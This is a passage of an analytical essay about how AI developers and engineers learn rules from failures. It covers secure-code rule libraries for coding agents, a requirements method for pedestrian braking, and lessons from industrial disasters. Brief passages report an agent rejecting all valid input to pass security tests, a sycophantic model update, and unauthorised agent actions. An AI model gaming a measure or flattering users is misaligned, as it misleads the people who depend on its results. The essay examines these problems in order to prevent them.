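| Codex | 51.3% → 51.4% | 41.7% → 50.6% | 81.3% → 98.5% |
| Claude Code | 46.3% → 49.8% | 36.9% → 48.5% | 79.7% → 97.1% |
| Qwen Code | 45.0% → 48.9% | 36.9% → 47.8% | 81.9% → 97.8% |

The share of working programs that were insecure fell by a factor of 7 to 12. The number of working programs didn't drop, though about half the programs still didn't work. When the researchers repeated the experiment with later tasks and supplied the library only at that point, the vulnerability rate fell to 11.5%.

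The researchers also removed parts of the system in shorter runs. When the system kept every revision it could apply, the secure share fell from 96.4% to 90.0%. Without the records of what the agent had read and changed and where it had failed, the share was 85.3%, no better than with the published principles. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Still, the second result suggests that a record of failures is much less useful if it shows only that something failed.

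### Where the learned rules stopped working

One of Codex's rules did harm outside the situation it came from. To keep programs from exposing sensitive data, it recommended a standard Python command for filling in templates. Some other tasks used web templates with double braces, which this command treats differently, so a greeting came out as "Hello, {Alice}!". Runs in which the agent opened this rule failed their functional tests 72% of the time, compared with 33% for the other runs on those tasks. The rule was too broad because it covered any template with placeholders.

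The method also failed to help with real software projects. On 48 test tasks, 13.0% of working code was secure with a library learned from similar tasks, compared with 13.5% without one. In one task, the agent had to add a feature to Jinja, a program that builds web pages from templates. It correctly followed the rule and made the *values* of page attributes safe, but the vulnerability was in their *names*.

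Guo and colleagues suggest three reasons for the poor result. First, many repairs depend on how a particular project handles security. Second, lessons from one project rarely fit another, and 98% of the security findings concerned a single task. Third, the agents made most of their edits long after last reading a rule, and in 10 of the 30 failures studied they never opened one. The experiment was small and used one agent, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

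### When the requirement may be wrong

PRECEPT takes its tests for granted. If a test fails, the code is wrong. Engineers who study other failures often have to ask whether the requirement was wrong, or whether they had misjudged the conditions of use. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, propose a method called REAL for deciding which of these to revise. Its basis is a formula from requirements engineering:

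D, S ⊨ R

R is what people need from the system, S is the system as built (including its training data), and D is what engineers assume about the world. The formula means that if the assumptions are true, the system meets the requirements. A failure is a case in which the system doesn't meet them.

Suppose an automatic braking system has to stop for pedestrians (R). It brakes when its detector is at least 50% confident that a pedestrian is present (S), and its engineers assume that pedestrians are visible to the camera (D). In a simulation, a child steps onto the road, the detector is 40% confident, and the car drives on. The engineers would then follow these steps.

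1. Check that the failure is valid. Children cross roads in clear weather, so this one is. A collision in fog too thick for anyone to drive in would show instead that the engineers had not stated the limits of use.
2. Name the obstacle, a condition that prevents the system from meeting the requirement. Here, the pedestrian looks too small in the picture. If other failures have the same obstacle, the engineers group them together.
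3. Choose what to revise. They could train the detector on more children or brake at lower confidence (S), specify the smallest pedestrian the system must detect and at what distance (R), or restrict the conditions of use (D).
4. Run the scenarios again, and look for new failures that the change has caused.

The second step generalizes from one missed child to a class of situations so that engineers can write a design rule. Like STPA, it starts with what must not happen and works backwards.

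Bennaceur and colleagues tried the method in a driving simulator with a widely used image detector. The original system failed consistently with children, and they compared several changes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger detector | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
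| Training on 50 examples of its own failures | Little change |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| Explicit limits on visibility, confidence and delay | Clearer claims, with no separate collision rate |

The paper attributes the late braking to the larger detector's slower response. But the detector was only 1.6 milliseconds slower per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 cm in that time. This delay is unlikely to explain a collision unless it built up over many images.

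They also conclude that engineers need to coordinate changes to the data, the model, the surrounding system and the requirements. The results don't establish this, because adding more children to the training data was enough to eliminate collisions with children in normal weather. The method may be useful because it leads engineers to consider gentle braking, which needs no retraining and would also help with pedestrians who are hard to see for other reasons. But a team without the method might also have thought of gentle braking, and the experiment included no such team for comparison.

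In REAL, stakeholders such as users and engineers decide which failures are acceptable and which assumptions to revise. No actual stakeholders took part in the experiment. The researchers set the goals, grouped the failures by hand and judged the results themselves.

This is a serious gap, because engineers can define away any failure by narrowing the assumptions. If the braking system's makers declared that it was not for use near children, the formula would hold again, but the car would still hit them. A sensible safeguard would be to require someone outside the development team to approve any new limit on use, and to require a control that keeps the system within that limit. If the limit ruled out driving in fog, for example, the car would have to detect fog and prevent driving.

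### Rules that nobody reads

People also fail to carry lessons from one project to the next. At the space research centre that Anandayuvaraj and colleagues studied, the organisation's software guideline is a 150-to-200-page PDF. One engineer said that even he couldn't list all its rules and that people did not consult it often. In PRECEPT's terms, those rules were unread and others were missing, since half of the ten engineers said the team did not write its lessons down.

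In practice, the engineers asked their most senior colleague. A project manager once called him in tears because a satellite would not start. He recognised the failure, which somebody had fixed three months earlier. This works only while he is there and people know to ask him. One engineer described a team that somebody joins and somebody leaves every six months.

The senior engineer had a questionnaire for reflecting on failures and another for applying the lessons to new designs, but none of the others mentioned using either. They all said they lacked time, though several admitted that repeating mistakes took longer. One said that groups that build satellite hardware keep a collection of typical faults, and he and others thought this was because hardware mistakes are expensive to fix. Two of the ten interviewees had also written the study, but they had little reason to make their own department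 look disorganised.

A shorter guideline would help, but the coding agents failed to apply even a short list of the relevant principles. A rule is probably more effective when it is built into the work, for example as an automatic check that runs whenever somebody adds a redirect. The check should link to the original failure, so a developer who wants to remove the check can see why it exists.

### Six lessons from older disasters

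Some rules fail because managers have reasons to ignore them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe six "unlearned lessons" from industrial disasters and argue that AI companies are repeating them. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model separates two classes.)

| Lesson | Disaster | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Operators and regulators discounted early incidents with the Therac-25, a radiation machine linked to several deaths in the 1980s | A healthcare model used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients |
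| Incentives work against safety | Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX-8, and fatal crashes followed | Companies reward teams for releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Haste becomes permanent | The US Navy cut safety work from the submarine *Scorpion*'s overhaul, and she was later lost | Companies describe their work as a race and ship test versions that others come to rely on |
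| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank's own test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, so its risk staff changed the model's assumptions | A former employee testified that Meta ignored its researchers' findings about Instagram and teenage girls' mental health |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Engineers ran the Chernobyl reactor in ways its designers had not intended, and investigators found no single failed component | Companies treat benchmark scores and filters as proof of safety |
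| Responsibility moves to the user | The pilots of Air France flight 447 took the blame for a crash that also involved the automation | A nurse takes the blame for missing a medical chatbot's dangerous advice |

The AI examples vary in strength. The healthcare model is a well-documented case, the nurse is hypothetical, and the entries on incentives, haste and benchmarks describe the industry in general. Not every AI company fits those general descriptions. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, shows that a release date does not always take priority.

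Appointing an official critic is one remedy, but the critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when coworkers saw the role as a formality.

They have more confidence in the "error budget" that engineers use to keep large websites running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. If a service may be unavailable for 0.1% of the time, its budget for a 30-day month is about 43 minutes. Once the service has used up those minutes, the team delays new features. Managers can overrule the limit, but must explain why in a postmortem. An AI company could set a similar budget for, say, unauthorised actions by its agents, although the only acceptable budget for the worst harms is zero. Tracking such actions would be harder than counting minutes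 of downtime, because somebody first has to detect them.

### Can a better model make a system safe?

The fifth lesson is central to the argument. According to Kroll and colleagues, much AI safety work improves a component on the assumption that this makes the whole system safer. Output filters, higher benchmark scores and training that makes a model follow instructions more closely can all be useful, but whether anyone comes to harm also depends on what the model is connected to, who relies on it and what managers do with a bad test result. Better performance can even increase harm, as when more accurate face recognition makes it easier to watch people.

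Improvement can also encourage wider use. If training halves a model's rate of harmful errors and its developer then gives it to three times as many people, the number of harmful errors rises by 50%.

People who work on models can reasonably reply that one model may run inside thousands of products, many of them built by small teams that will never analyse a hazard. Making the model more honest about what it has done helps all those teams at once, whereas improving one company's culture helps only that company's products. Researchers can also test changes to a model by running it with and without them, as Guo and colleagues did, but nobody can repeat the years before Chernobyl with different management. Organisational reform can also leave a technical fault in place. The NTSB's recommendations after the Tempe crash, for example, did not cover the driving software.

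Kroll and colleagues accept that work on components is necessary, so the dispute is mostly about whether it is enough and where to put more effort. They are right that it is not enough. OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face break-in showed that the same model could behave far better with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. The evidence on where to put more effort is thinner, and they acknowledge that few studies have examined whether documentation and similar practices make AI systems safer.

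### Hindsight and small numbers

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning the outcome, that it was easier to predict than it was. It can lead engineers to write a rule against something that is just as common when nothing goes wrong. The six lessons are open to this criticism because they come from known disasters. Suppose 18 of 20 organisations that had a disaster were working in a hurry, but so were 16 of 20 that did not. Haste would be a poor warning sign even though it preceded 90% of the disasters.

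A possible remedy is to give reviewers the records of past projects, some of which failed, with the outcomes removed. If the reviewers would have stopped as many of the successes as the failures, the warning signs are weak. A company can also hold a "premortem" before launch, in which the team imagines that the project has failed and suggests reasons. This lets people voice doubts before they know the outcome, though it will produce many worries that never come true.

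Most rules also rest on very few cases. In the braking experiment, two collisions in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 26%. Real accidents are usually rarer, so a company may have only one to draw a rule from. It can add near misses, failures that researchers have produced on purpose, and, if the companies classify faults in the same way, cases from other companies. PRECEPT keeps its measurements of rejected revisions and combines them with later measurements. Of the 96 revisions it accepted, 29 needed more than one round of evidence. A team of people could do something similar by recording how many cases support each rule and treating a rule with only one case as provisional.

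### Rival explanations and short-lived models

Sometimes several explanations fit a failure equally well, and each leads to a different rule. If an agent writes an unsafe redirect, it may never have learned about the danger, or it may know about the danger but fail to recognize it in this case. The best way to choose between the explanations is to run an experiment in which they predict different results. PRECEPT can rerun a failed task with increasingly specific advice. If a reminder is enough, the agent probably knew about the danger already, but if only a description of the repair helps, it probably didn't.

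Companies make this problem worse when they make several fixes at once. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI changed its isolation, monitoring and training, which was sensible because it could not risk another attack. But if such attacks stop, nobody will know which change was responsible, so other developers won't know which to copy. The company could find out later by switching off one safeguard at a time in a test environment with no internet connection.

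A model may also be out of use before anyone has tested a rule drawn from its failures, but there is some evidence that good rules outlast the model. The library that Guo and colleagues developed with Qwen3.6 raised the secure share of Mistral Medium 3.5's working code from 81.9% to 97.3%. The library developed with Mistral itself raised it only to 91.2%. Mistral's library raised Qwen3.6's share only from 81.9% to 86.5%, about as much as the published principles did. Rules learned in Python reduced the share of working programs in several other languages, so a change of task may matter more than a change of model.

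Developers can keep the tasks behind each rule and run them on every new model, with and without the rule. If the new model does equally well without the rule, they can consider removing it. Unnecessary rules give an agent more to read, and an agent with PRECEPT's finished library read roughly twice as much text per task as one without it. But removing a rule is also a change that needs testing, as Anthropic learned when it removed an old workaround.

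### Targets and selective publication

Once a rule has a measure attached, people and models start working towards the measure. For example, a program that refuses all input passes every security test. In an early trial by Guo and colleagues, a library written by a model led the agent to reject valid input, and the agent scored worse than one with no library. They then counted a program as a success only if it was secure *and* worked. Pairing two measures that pull in opposite directions makes cheating harder. A separate set of tests that nobody uses for training also helps, but neither method will reveal a harm that both measures miss.

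Documents can become targets too. Kroll and colleagues warn that a company can produce the required paperwork without reducing any risk, and that many irrelevant documents can be worse than none. An auditor could guard against this by picking a few rules at random and asking the company to show one design that each rule changed. If the company can't find one, the rule probably has no effect in practice.

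Finally, companies mostly choose which failures to publish, and this affects the rules that everyone else can learn. Outsiders know about the flattering GPT-4o update and the decline in Claude's answers partly because users noticed them. Failures that stay inside a company may have different causes. If they more often involve agents in training, for example, rules based on the public cases will focus too much on chatbots.

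Aviation and medicine have systems that protect people who report hazards. A similar system for AI could let engineers send reports to an independent body, which would remove the names and publish the lessons. But removing enough detail to hide the company may also remove the model version, settings and instructions, which other engineers may need to reproduce the failure. The body could keep the full record and test proposed rules against it, so other developers would learn which rules had worked without seeing the company's data.
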